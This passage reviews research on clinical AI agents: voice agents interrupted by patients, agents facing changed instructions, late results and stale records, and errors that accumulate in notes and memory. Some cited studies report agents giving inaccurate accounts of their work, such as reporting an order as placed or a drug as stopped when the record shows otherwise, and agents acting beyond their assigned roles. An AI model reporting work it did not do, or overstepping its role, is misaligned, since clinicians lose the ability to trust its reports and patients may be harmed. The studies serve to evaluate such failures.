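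All tests of Asclepius and its components used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 in HealthAgentBench suggests that newer models may forget fewer treatments without these additions. They might also benefit less from the additions.

The Asclepius results don't compare the agent with doctors, although doctors handled some of the 48 simulator encounters in the earlier check. Without a physician score for these ten shifts, it is unclear whether 2.94 for critical actions is poor or close to what a lone doctor with twelve patients would manage. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* shows that such a comparison is feasible for individual patients, because its agent, MIRA, and two groups of physicians questioned the same simulated patients. A comparison over a whole shift would also need to record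 how doctors divided their time.

### Outages, mass casualties and other untested conditions

Luo and colleagues proposed exposing agents to several emergencies at once and to failures of the hospital's systems, a broader set of tests than anyone has reported so far. Asia Business Daily's *Seoul National University Hospital and Harvard Medical School Unveil World’s First Medical AI Simulator*, from April 2026, describes stress tests with network outages and mass-casualty events as part of CES. The Asclepius experiments included neither and used a single department with the same beds, staff and shift length each time, so they don't show how the agent would cope if the laboratory system failed or two nurses went home sick.

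According to Asia Business Daily, the planned composite score combines patients' outcomes with measures of hospital efficiency, such as length of stay and bed use, and penalises an agent that concentrates resources on one patient at the expense of others. It is also broader than the four scores in the Asclepius experiments, which measure care patient by patient. In those experiments, an agent could order an unnecessary MRI scan and delay another patient's scan, but the delay would affect its score only if it made the second patient's care late or incomplete.

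The simulation also ends with the shift and doesn't follow patients beyond the emergency department. The Rajpurkar Lab aims to simulate an entire hospital, including every handoff. In the current version, a bacterial culture takes about 24 hours, so its result cannot arrive before a six-hour shift ends. If an agent takes a culture and starts a broad antibiotic, someone must check the result the next day and perhaps change the drug. CES can record that the agent ordered the culture, but not whether anyone reads the result.

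## Experiments that interrupt an agent during its work

In the simulated emergency department, patients get worse while the agent works, but nobody talks over the agent or changes its instructions. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (August 2026) tested interruptions on a clinical voice agent that phones people after cataract surgery, asks about symptoms and answers questions. When a simulated patient changed the subject during an answer, all four language models they tested left out part of the required advice in every call.

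### How an interruption removes safety advice

Many voice agents are a chain of three programs. The first turns the patient's speech into text, the second, a language model, writes a reply, and the third reads the reply aloud. If the patient interrupts, the system stops speaking and removes the unspoken part of the reply from the transcript. The model then writes its next reply from that shortened transcript.

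Suppose the patient asks whether it is normal to be sensitive to bright light. The full answer is that some sensitivity is normal while the eyes adjust, a red and painful eye needs assessment, and sunglasses help in mild cases. The reassurance comes first, so a patient who interrupts after one sentence misses the warning about a red and painful eye.

The model could still recover the warning, because its instructions contain the passage the answer was based on. But the transcript doesn't show that the warning was not delivered. If the answer was cut off at the end of a sentence, it looks like a short, complete answer in the transcript.

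### Three types of interruption and four tests

Ellis and colleagues took their types of interruption from conversation analysis, the study of how people take turns in speech:

- In a transitional overlap, the patient mistakes the end of one sentence for the end of the agent's turn and responds while the agent is starting the next sentence.
- In a recognitional overlap, the patient guesses what the agent is about to say and answers early.
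- In a competitive overlap, the patient deliberately cuts in to correct the agent or change the subject.

Two of the four tests covered history-taking, where the agent had to ask whether the eye was red. The simulated patient cut in just before the word "red" and either said everything was fine or brought up blurred vision. The other two tests used the question about bright light. The patient either said "okay, thanks" after the first sentence or asked another question before the agent finished the warning.

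An LLM judge read a transcript of each call as the patient would have heard it. A history-taking call passed if the agent asked the whole question about redness at some point or the patient volunteered the answer. In the other tests, a call passed only if the agent conveyed all three points, so a call that left out the advice about sunglasses failed. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models tested. It agreed with human annotators on 59 of 60 history-taking calls and 58 of 60 calls with answers.

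The study comprised 1,360 simulated calls. Each model had 30 calls with an interruption and 30 without in each of the four tests, and the remaining calls tested apologies and stronger instructions. These are the shares of interrupted calls that failed:

| Patient's interruption | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking: "all good there" (recognitional) | 40.0% | 36.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
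| History-taking: raises blurred vision (competitive) | 0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 23.3% |
| Answer: "okay, thanks" (transitional) | 23.3% | 83.3% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Answer: asks another question (competitive) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without an interruption, the models almost always asked about redness. In the test where the patient asked another question, three models gave the complete answer in all 30 uninterrupted calls, and Llama failed in four. The interruption therefore caused nearly all of the failures in the interrupted calls.

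When the model was interrupted during history-taking, a polite "all good there" did more harm than a change of subject, probably because it looks like an answer. The patient had heard only something like "Is your eye currently", but the model could treat the reply as a denial of redness and move on to the next symptom. A clinician reading the model's summary might then see a symptom ruled out that nobody had asked about.

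The agent failed in all 30 calls (95% confidence interval 88.6% to 100%), but this interval applies only to one scripted conversation. Every call used the same question about light, the same kind of patient and the same interruption point. The patient also had only four questions and interrupted the third answer with the fourth, which left the agent few turns to return to the interrupted answer. Other questions could give quite different failure rates.

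### Apologies and stronger instructions

Some of the simulated patients had apologised for interrupting, and the models seemed to respond differently to them. Ellis and colleagues therefore repeated the history-taking test with two fixed sentences, "I'm having blurry vision" and "Sorry to interrupt, but I'm having blurry vision". The apology cut Gemini's failure rate from 66.7% to 0% but raised GPT-5.4 mini's from 60.0% to 76.7%. Llama's rate hardly changed, and Claude Haiku did not fail with either sentence.

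This also casts doubt on Gemini's original figure in that test. The 23.3% lies between the rates with and without an apology, so it may largely reflect how many simulated patients happened to apologize. The same model could fail much more often in a hospital where patients apologize less.

The researchers also tried stronger instructions for answering questions, which required the agent to return to any unfinished answer and never move on before giving any remaining safety advice. Three of the four models still failed in all ten interrupted calls, and Gemini failed in nine.

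However, Claude Haiku failed in six fewer calls out of ten, and Gemini in five fewer, when an apology was added to the patient's question. Each version was tested in only ten calls, but the difference suggests that these two models could recover the advice when something alerted them to the interruption. Ellis and colleagues propose, but have not tested, giving the agent a separate checklist of everything a call must cover, with each item left open until the patient has heard it.

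### How often real patients cut in

The researchers also reviewed 35 real follow-up calls made by a deployed voice agent. In 20 of them, the patient and the agent spoke at the same time during history-taking, an answer or the closing summary. Of the 27 overlaps, 17 were transitional, 7 were recognitional and 3 were competitive.

Only one of the 27 overlaps was a competitive interruption of an answer, the situation in which every model failed every time. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but a service that makes thousands of calls would probably encounter such interruptions regularly. Fourteen of the overlaps were transitional overlaps during history-taking, the most common situation, which none of the four tests covered. The tests match only 10 of the 27 overlaps. Seven of those 10 were recognitional overlaps in history-taking, where the models failed in 37% to 83% of simulated calls,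 and that row of the table is probably the most relevant to a hospital.

The review counted overlaps but not how often the agent recovered from them, so it doesn't show how many real patients missed a question or a warning.

Four of the six authors work for Ufonia, which develops the agent. The company has little reason to exaggerate such failures, but it has a commercial interest in how buyers judge voice agents. A test by another group would help, and the released code makes one possible.

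The researchers switched off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it replies, because reasoning can delay an answer by several seconds. This is realistic for a phone call, but an agent that works on records in the background can take longer, so these failure rates may not apply to it. They also do not apply to voice systems that keep the agent's full reply in the transcript and mark where the patient cut in.

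### Changed instructions during web tasks

Agents that work in software may already have acted on old instructions by the time new ones arrive. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this outside healthcare in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum.

Each task began with a flawed instruction. After the agent had taken about 60% of the steps it would have needed for that instruction, the user sent a message that added a missing detail, corrected a wrong one or withdrew an unnecessary requirement. The agent then continued from the same point on the website. It succeeded if the final result matched the corrected instruction.

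The table gives the share of tasks each model solved, calculated from the published counts. The figures in brackets are for runs in which the model never received the message:

| Model | Detail added | Detail revised | Requirement withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
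| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All six models used the message, and most of the improvement came within about ten actions of receiving it. But the table does not show how much the interruption reduced performance. Measuring that would require comparing these runs with runs in which the agent had the correct instruction from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 failed almost half the tasks, which may be due partly to the interruption and partly to the difficulty of the websites.

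There is some evidence that agents do worse when a message withdraws a requirement. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 50 of these tasks without the message but failed six of them with it. Mistral Large 3 solved 21 without the message but failed 10 of them with it. Some of these failures may be due to chance.

Zou and colleagues also conclude that weaker models handle late interruptions less well. This conclusion needs checking because the published figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical for every website at three of the four interruption times, which is almost certainly an error.

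### Results that arrive while an agent is working

A user who corrects an agent tells it that something has changed, but a new laboratory result often appears in a patient's record without any such notice. The agent then has to work out whether the result affects anything already done. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation in software, office and planning tasks, where a main agent gives parts of a task to subagents and continues working until their results arrive.

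The benchmark has 200 tasks, 25 for each of eight kinds of event. Software holds back each result until the main agent reaches a suitable point, such as receiving an earlier report. This makes it easier to compare agents that work at different speeds.

For every event, a hidden list specifies what the agent must change, what it must keep, what it must not do and what it must check again. The score for the event is

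100 × (*P* + *Q*) / 2

where *P* is the average mark for the items on the list that apply and *Q* is the mark for the final result. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. Its marks of 1, 1 and 0 gave a *P* of 2/3. The final proposal was right, so *Q* was 1 and the score was 83.3.

Nine agents attempted each task three times. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score, 45.1, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra with 39.7, and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, 19.2. In a separate check with three of the agents, programs written with knowledge of the correct response scored 96.4 to 98.8, so the tasks were feasible. The scores varied greatly with the kind of event:

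| What arrives | Correct response | Average of nine agents | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late result that overrides earlier information | Revise the affected work | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| An outdated result | Keep the current version | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Conflicting results | Judge by evidence, not order of arrival | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| A copy of an earlier result | Do not repeat the work | 8.6 | 15.5 |
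| A partial result, then the full one | Treat the first as provisional | 21.3 | 29.8 |
| A subagent's failure | Redo that part only | 12.2 | 35.8 |
| A result that widens the task | Extend the work it affects | 57.5 | 66.9 |
| A key result, delayed while capacity shrinks | Decide what is worth waiting for | 60.7 | 80.5 |

Some of these averages are lower because an agent scored zero if it finished before the event reached it. The eight kinds of event also used different tasks. The score of 8.6 therefore does not show that agents repeated work in more than 90% of cases, or that duplicates are the hardest event to handle.

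Zeng and colleagues also found that the agents completed, on average, 26.0% of tasks in full when results arrived one at a time and 29.7% when all the results arrived together. All nine agents did better when the results arrived together, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. Waiting for every result helps a little in these tasks, but a clinic cannot hold back an urgent potassium value until the rest of the day's results are ready.

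### Four ways to mishandle an interruption

In the three experiments, an agent may ignore the interruption, abandon the original task, redo valid work or act on a withdrawn instruction. A single success rate would count these different failures together.

An agent ignores the event when it carries on as if nothing had arrived. To see how that would score, Zeng and colleagues had three models continue their work without access to the new result. These runs still scored between 3.7 and 16.1 because some of the unchanged work was valid. Ignoring the event is unsafe persistence if the agent has already read the new information and should have changed its plan in response.

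When the voice agents answered the new question and never returned to the warning, they abandoned part of the original task, as interrupted emergency doctors sometimes do. This failure is hard to spot in a transcript, because the agent did respond to the patient's latest concern.

Redoing valid work can harm patients, even when it looks diligent. If the laboratory sends the same potassium result twice, an agent might order two repeat samples. The extra sample would be a nuisance, but giving a second dose of a drug in response to a duplicate message could injure the patient.

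Zou and colleagues describe a failed run in which an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a different place. The map still contained the old starting point, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. A clinical agent could similarly tell the cardiologist that it has stopped a drug while the order is still active in the record. The reply alone would not reveal the mistake, so a test has to check the order too.

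Telling an agent to reconsider everything after each event should make it less likely to ignore new information but more likely to repeat finished work. Zeng and colleagues told three agents to keep completed work and rebuild the rest of their plan after every result. The agents scored only 2.6 to 3.5 points higher and made 7.5% to 10.2% more calls to the model. The researchers did not report whether the agents actually rebuilt their plans, so doing so may raise scores by more than this.

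### What applies to clinical record work

The failure rates from websites and software tasks should not be applied to hospitals, where the work, the tools and the consequences of a mistake are different. The models in the web experiment also date from 2025.

These kinds of failure are likely to carry over to clinical agents, which share the features they depend on. A clinical agent has a context full of earlier text and has already changed something outside that context, and new information may not indicate which earlier steps it affects. Async-RBench's hidden list would also suit clinical tests. When the woman reports vomiting, the agent would have to bring the blood test forward, alert the doctor, keep the question about spironolactone open, avoid ordering a duplicate sample and check that the earlier appointment exists.

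Of these experiments, the voice one applies most directly to healthcare, at least for agents that phone patients. The woman's agent might tell her that her potassium is a little high and that she needs another test, and then explain which symptoms require urgent help. If she says "okay, thanks" before the agent gets to the symptoms, she may never hear them. If she later vomits, she might not report it because she doesn't know it matters.

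### When the record changes between reading and acting

An agent can also go wrong without receiving any message. For example, it may read a patient's allergies, spend several minutes on a plan, and then order a drug without seeing a new allergy that a nurse added in the meantime. Computer security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents and collects tasks in which one step reads something that a later step assumes is unchanged. Its examples concern emails and calendars, but the same problem can occur with an allergy list.

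Many clinical benchmarks cannot test how an agent handles interruptions. In *PhysicianBench*, only the agent changes the record. MedAgentBench, a set of 300 clinical record tasks, does not store the agent's changes. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), MedAgentBench checks that an order has a readable format and reports success, but never sends the order to the record server. An agent that looked for its order afterwards would not find it.

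*When Evidence Changes* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. An agent first uses a patient's pharmacy records for a medication task. The researchers then withdraw one record because it belongs to another patient, or replace an order with a version with a different drug strength, and the agent has to use the records again. After a withdrawal, the agent has to drop any drug that appeared only in the withdrawn record and keep drugs that other records still support. After a replacement, it has to adopt the new strength and keep every other valid medication. The test can detect both the use of withdrawn information and the loss of valid entries. But the records change between two uses, not in the minutes between reading an allergy list and placing an order.

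*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) covers a related problem, faults in the record system itself. The system may return old or incomplete data, or an order may go through without the agent receiving a confirmation. Without a confirmation, an agent that orders again could create a duplicate, while one that does nothing might leave the patient with no order. The MedGuard software decides whether to repeat an order by comparing matching entries from before and after the attempt. If the data is old, it reads the current record again.

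Similar safeguards for general agents act at different times. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) links each piece of text in the agent's context to its source. When the source changes, the software can refresh the text, add a warning, hide the text or make the agent reread the source. Before allowing an agent's actions, *REVISE* (2026) checks them against every revision made since the work began.

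Blocking an order after any change to a record would be too strict for a busy ward, because most changes do not affect a given order. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of check for agents that manage computer systems. A version check stops an action if anything in the relevant entry has changed, while a check of the facts stops it only if the conditions that made the action acceptable no longer hold. If the agent were about to confirm the next day's potassium test, a version check could stop it because a clerk had corrected the woman's phone number. A check of the facts would allow that correction but stop the agent if a new potassium value had arrived. But someone has to list the important facts in advance, and the list might not include a free-text message about vomiting.

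Rereading the record doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In the adrenal case in *PhysicianBench*, the agent found the right note and then contradicted it. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) examines this gap between seeing new evidence and acting on it in simulated hospital care. The agent receives instructions to treat newly released evidence as the main update before returning to an earlier goal, which an agent in ordinary use might not have.

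*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that would score the agent's decision itself. In one task, a detail arrives after the agent has drafted a clinical note. In another, an interruption occurs during a patient handover. Two qualified annotators decide beforehand which facts the agent should keep, revise or discard, and a third reviewer settles disagreements. The agent gains credit for facts it keeps or corrects and loses credit for outdated ones. The score for calling in a clinician can also penalise a missed call more heavily than an unnecessary one. The test is still only a design, and the paper recommends a small pilot supervised by clinicians as the next step.

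## Experiments in which disruptions and errors accumulate

Most interruption experiments disturb a task once and then let the agent carry on. On a ward, a second problem may arrive before anyone has solved the first. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), Bai, Ding and Taylor gave agents technical faults, distressed patients and staffing problems that grew worse over three phases. As other options ran out, the agents increasingly turned to people for help.

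### Twelve tasks that keep getting harder

The twelve tasks came from earlier research with people who work in or use healthcare. Five were set in an emergency department and included registering patients and delivering supplies. Three were set in long-term rehabilitation and four in a sleep clinic. Bai and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-5.5 and five times with Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 120 trajectories.

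In each phase (light, medium and heavy), the agent received an update about its equipment, one about the person it was dealing with, and one about staff, queues or backup procedures. It replied with a plan of action and a separate assessment of the situation. The whole conversation stayed in its context, so a problem left over from the light phase remained in the heavy one.

The updates followed a script, so the original problem remained and the next update made the situation worse, however good the agent's plan was.

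### A patient with a cut finger

In one registration task, GPT-5.5 was checking in a patient who had cut a finger badly while cooking. In the light phase, the software failed to synchronise its data once, the patient was calm, and three people were waiting. The agent planned to retry once, continue collecting details, and ask the patient to speak up if the bleeding got worse.

In the medium phase, synchronisation failed again and other terminals had the same fault. Five people were now waiting, and the patient's bandage was getting soaked. The agent asked triage staff to assess the patient at once and told the patient to press on the bandage and raise the hand. It switched to a minimal registration stored on the device and planned to flag the case as urgent when the system recovered. Somebody would still have to transfer those details later.

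By the heavy phase, the system had broken down completely and there was no manual fallback. The patient had a numb hand and had waited 20 minutes. Eight people were waiting, two of them with potentially urgent symptoms. The agent stopped trying to register anyone and sent the triage or charge nurse an emergency alert that also mentioned those two patients. It then reported the fault to technical staff.

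These plans look sensible, and the agent kept track of the injury while the computer problem grew. But in the medium phase it had already asked for an immediate assessment, and the script didn't show whether anyone received the request.

### Help from people who may not be free

Bai and colleagues coded what each plan contained. These are the numbers of plans, out of 120 in each phase:

| What the plan contained | Light | Medium | Heavy |
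|---|---|---|---|
| A request for human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Completion that depended on a person | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| An urgent request for support | 0 | 61 | 102 |
| A retry or another way for the agent to advance the task | 104 | 59 | 31 |
| A specific task for an identifiable role or team | 5 | 59 | 62 |
| Action beyond the agent's assigned role | 6 | 23 | 49 |

The agents may have been right to turn to people more often. A registration agent should call a nurse when a patient's hand goes numb, and it should stop retrying software that cannot recover. The design also pushed agents to seek help, because the later updates deliberately removed resources and ways to recover. The increase from 10 to 120 is therefore partly due to the script, and an agent in a hospital with working backups might ask for help less often.

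The same requests may also shift work to teams that are already short-staffed. In one rehabilitation task, several residents were waiting and no staff were present, yet GPT-5.5 classed escalation as required. In a sleep clinic task, it classed escalation as justified even though the staff were on a break. All 120 plans in the heavy phase included a request for human support, but only 62 assigned a specific task to an identifiable role or team. For the other 58, someone would first have to work out who should do what. The German nurses and physicians interviewed by Mache's group expected agents to create this kind of extra work.

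The study cannot show which interpretation is right. The agents wrote plans but executed nothing, so no nurse left one patient to help another. The codes record whether a kind of action appeared, not whether it was appropriate. For example, telling the patient to press on the bandage counted as action beyond a registration agent's role, although it is ordinary first aid. To tell whether the agents were being cautious or transferring work, clinicians would need to judge each request, and a simulator with limited staff would be needed to measure how the request affected other patients.

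One researcher assigned the codes, consulting two language models on borderline cases, and a second researcher reviewed them. Nobody coded the plans independently, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall direction of the results, which was the same for both models.

The agents also filled in questionnaires designed for people. Their average workload score rose from 29.4 out of 100 in the light phase to 65.9 in the heavy phase. Their negative mood score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.01 before any disruption to 2.59. These answers are not evidence that the models felt strain. The rating for physical demand rose from 12.8 to 25.0, although the models only wrote text. The scores may simply reflect how bad the described situation sounds.

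### What happens when tasks get longer

Long tasks can cause failures even if nothing disturbs the agent. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, HORIZON, to study this outside healthcare. They lengthened tasks by adding steps the agent could not skip or by joining several tasks together. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced more than 3,100 trajectories on tasks involving websites, computer systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

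In the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% at the shortest length to 40.7%, 25.9% and finally 7.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. Independent slips would not produce such a steep fall. If every part of a longer task had a separate 92.6% chance of success, the agent would need about 34 parts before its overall chance dropped to 7.4%:

0.926³⁴ ≈ 0.07

Longer tasks must therefore have been harder in some other way as well. In the robot tests, the model had to write its whole plan before the arms moved, so it could not correct the plan if a block was dropped. A clinical agent usually gets some feedback after each step, so these figures are a poor guide to its failure rate.

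Wang and colleagues conclude that the kinds of failure also change as tasks grow longer, with errors in dividing a goal into steps and failures of memory coming to dominate. Memory failures include losing information that no longer fits in the context and ignoring an instruction that is still there. In one run on a shopping site, the agent found the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, but kept leaving the page without reporting it until it reached the limit of 60 steps.

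That conclusion is plausible, but the published chart breaks down failure types by area of work, not task length, so it doesn't show how the mix changes as tasks get longer. One group, which includes planning errors, misread instructions and accumulated mistakes, makes up 72.5% of failures. The other, which includes memory failures and false assumptions, makes up 27.5%. An LLM judge assigned the types, and its labels agreed well with one human annotator's on 40 trajectories.

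*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to hospital chores, though none involves a patient. A simulated one-armed robot has to complete five steps in a row, each starting from whatever the previous one left behind. The results published so far are preliminary and come from 15 of 60 planned runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra each worked on three of the ten chores, with one run per starting situation.

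Two of the 15 runs completed all five steps. All 15 passed the first step, for which the instructions spelled out what to do. Eight passed the second step, four passed the third, and two passed both the fourth and fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of completing all five steps is 1.7% to 40.5%, and there are too few runs to rank the models. The low scores are partly intended, because the developers aim to adjust the chores until Opus 5.5 typically passes only one or two steps.

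One chore tests whether an agent remembers something it saw only once. Before the end of an operation, the robot has to take back one of two pairs of forceps, and a card in its first camera picture shows which pair the surgeon is keeping. Later pictures replace the first one in the agent's context, so the agent has to write down what the card showed. In six runs, the robot took the correct pair three times, the pair the surgeon was keeping twice, and neither pair once. Four of its five picks were the curved forceps, so some of the correct picks may reflect a preference for that shape. An agent that hears about a salt substitute only once during a phone call also depends on its own notes.

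Another task required the robot to push an infusion pole to a mark. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra each pushed it once, then spent nearly all their remaining actions looking around. The pole was still 89 and 52 centimetres from the mark, respectively. Neither push produced an error message, so an agent that responded only to error messages would have had no reason to try again.

A HospitalBench run ends at the first failed step, so the results show where an agent first fails but not what happens when it continues from its own mistake.

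### A false diagnosis that passes into the next note

An agent's mistake can outlast the task when the agent writes it into the patient's record. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed feedback from clinicians who use AI to draft their notes. It describes notes that left out important details or contained invented diagnoses, histories or treatment plans. The feedback gives no error rate, but it shows how false information can enter a record.

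*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested how an unsupported diagnosis in a clinical note affects a later summary. The study used records of 300 real hospital admissions from before language models wrote notes. One model reworded a passage in a note to create a control version, then added an unsupported diagnosis to the same passage as an unresolved possibility. A second model read each version of the record and summarised the hospital stay for the discharge letter.

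The researchers counted the false diagnosis as carried forward only if it appeared in the summary of the altered record and not in the summary of the control. If *m*₁ is 1 when the first summary mentions it and 0 when it does not, and *m*₀ is the same for the control, the rate is the average of

*m*₁ × (1 − *m*₀)

Excluding cases in which the second model would have suggested the diagnosis anyway, the main model carried forward 24.6% of false diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Rates for five other models ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first kind and 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. The summaries almost always still presented the false diagnosis as a possibility, and the usual measures of summary quality did not change detectably.

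A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries and found that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported, so the rates above include some reasonable suggestions. Seven of the 14 had passed into the summary, and the clinician thought that five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. For example, if an agent added "possible adrenal insufficiency" to the record of the woman with high potassium, the next reader might order hormone tests and look less closely at her spironolactone, because adrenal insufficiency can also raise potassium.

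Accurate-looking summaries caused a smaller problem. When AI-written summaries made up half the record, an LLM judge rated the new summary's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when copied human text of the same length filled that half. The difference was about half the normal variation between runs. Rewording human notes with AI had no detectable effect, so the content of the added summaries mattered more than whether AI wrote them.

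The experiment covered one round of writing and reading, and Liu and colleagues leave the effect of several rounds to future work. If each summary replaced the notes it summarized, a false diagnosis with a 24.6% chance of surviving each round would survive three rounds only about 1.5% of the time. But hospitals keep old notes, so the error stays in the original note, and every copy gives a later reader another chance to repeat it.

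### Mistakes in an agent's own memory

Some agents also keep a private memory of earlier cases, which clinicians may never read. To test whether an agent keeps repeating a mistake stored there, researchers could plant one in a clinical agent's memory, let the agent continue with the same patients for weeks and count the repetitions. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Experiments with general-purpose models suggest that it would be worth testing how errors accumulate in healthcare agents. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors could persist over several turns of conversation, mostly because the model had saved them in its memory. Correcting the memory worked better than correcting only the conversation, and correcting both removed nearly all of the errors' remaining effect.

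Deleting a wrong entry from an agent's memory may come too late to undo its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines agents that turn past work into general lessons. A wrong lesson influences later work, and the agent then draws new lessons from that work. For instance, an agent might conclude from one uneventful case that a slightly high potassium result can always wait a day. Deleting that lesson would not remove others the agent had since derived from it.

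Clinical projects have come close to testing how disruptions and errors accumulate. *LearnActCoder* (2026) describes an agent that assigns billing codes to clinical notes and stores its past errors to avoid repeating them. The memory improved its procedure codes on 150 notes, but the experiments did not examine outdated or corrupted memories. *MSM-Mem* (2026) presents a memory system for medical agents and lists as one risk that wrong entries can cause further errors.

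*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory system that stores the patient's account separately from the clinical record and flags conflicts between them. General-purpose memory systems often replace an older fact with the user's latest statement. If the woman says she no longer takes spironolactone, such a system might erase the drug even though her prescription is still active. The test used 675 coaching sessions with 26 patients and combined real transcripts with invented clinical situations. It measured whether the system could find a conflict, but not what an agent does after missing one.

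### A system that kept rewriting its own instructions

An agent can also change the instructions it works from. Cagan, Fard and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital studied such a system in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (2026). It searched clinical text for symptoms, and after each round it reviewed its results and rewrote its instructions to do better.

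*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the Massachusetts General Hospital group's own summary, reports results for shortness of breath (present in 23% of cases), chest pain (12%) and brain fog after COVID (3%). Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system found, swung between 1.0 and 0.0 from one round to the next, and the swings were worse for rarer symptoms.

Accuracy can hide this failure when a symptom is rare. Among 1,000 patients, 30 would have brain fog, so a system that always answered "no" would be 97% accurate. In the experiment, the system reached 95% accuracy on brain fog without finding any cases. Rarity may also contribute to the swings, because a test set of 200 patients would include only about six with brain fog, and finding or missing one would change sensitivity by 17 percentage points.

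The researchers first added a second agent to watch the process and correct it, but this made the swings worse. When the system had become too cautious, the second agent pushed it to find more cases. The system then went too far, and the next revision overcorrected in the other direction.

Letting all the rounds finish and then choosing the best version worked. On brain fog, the system then did 331% better than word lists written by experts, and on chest pain it did 7% better. The 331% is a relative gain, and a low starting score could account for much of it. The Asclepius researchers chose among their revised manuals in a similar way.

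Choosing a version afterwards is safe during development, when no patient depends on the versions in between. It does not help a hospital whose agent rewrites its own instructions while in use, because the version with zero sensitivity might be the one in use that day. The hospital would have to test each revision on cases with known answers before releasing it, and measure sensitivity as well as accuracy.

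Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital present the instability as a general property of systems that improve themselves, but their evidence from three symptoms in one system is too limited to establish this. Other designs may be more stable. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a system that changes its prescribing rules only when the same error recurs across patients, so that one unusual case does not change the rules for everyone.

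So far, few deployed agents revise themselves like this. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey across industries, 9% of 53 agents used software that automatically improved their instructions.

### How much time the experiments cover

None of these experiments follows an agent through months of work. The patient with the cut finger waits 20 minutes, HospitalBench's chains have five steps, and in the discharge summary experiment an error is passed along only once. The coaching data average about 26 sessions per patient, but the researchers used them to test a memory system, not to observe an agent in continuous use. ClinEnv replays hospital stays that last for days, but it deletes the agent's decisions after every stage.

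The six-hour emergency shift is probably the longest experiment in which the clock kept running and the agent's earlier actions stayed in effect. The agent followed its manual less as the hours passed. An agent that ran around the clock for six months would work for about 4,400 hours, or 730 such shifts. It would also see some patients repeatedly and read its own earlier notes about them.

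## Evidence from agents and automated devices in use

Systems used in real care can run for months, far longer than a six-hour simulated shift. But the language-model systems with the best published records still work under a clinician, so their results provide little evidence of how agents behave alone. Automated insulin pumps, an older technology, act alone and can serve as a comparison.

| System | What it does without a clinician | Time observed | Measure | Publisher |
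|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscribe, which updates the chart during a visit | Produces chart entries and orders while the clinician talks to the patient | 3 months | 107 comments from users | Canvas Medical, the developer |
| Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah | Questions the patient and recommends a renewal, which a physician has to approve | 5 months | Agreement with physicians | State of Utah, from the company's data |
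| AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work in Kenya | Gives advice only | First half of 2025 | Errors that physicians found in visit records | Penda Health and OpenAI, the developers |
| Control-IQ, which controls an insulin pump | Adjusts insulin day and night | 6 months | Time in the target glucose range, serious events | University researchers |

### An agent that updates the chart during a visit

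Hyperscribe listens to a consultation and turns it into commands, which are changes to the patient's chart such as adding a diagnosis or creating a medication order. It processes the conversation in short segments and can revise its earlier output after each one. For example, if the patient mentions a diagnosis late in the visit, the agent can correct what it wrote about her symptoms.

In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) analysed 107 comments that clinicians left between September and December 2025. The paper doesn't state whether a clinician has to approve each command before it takes effect.

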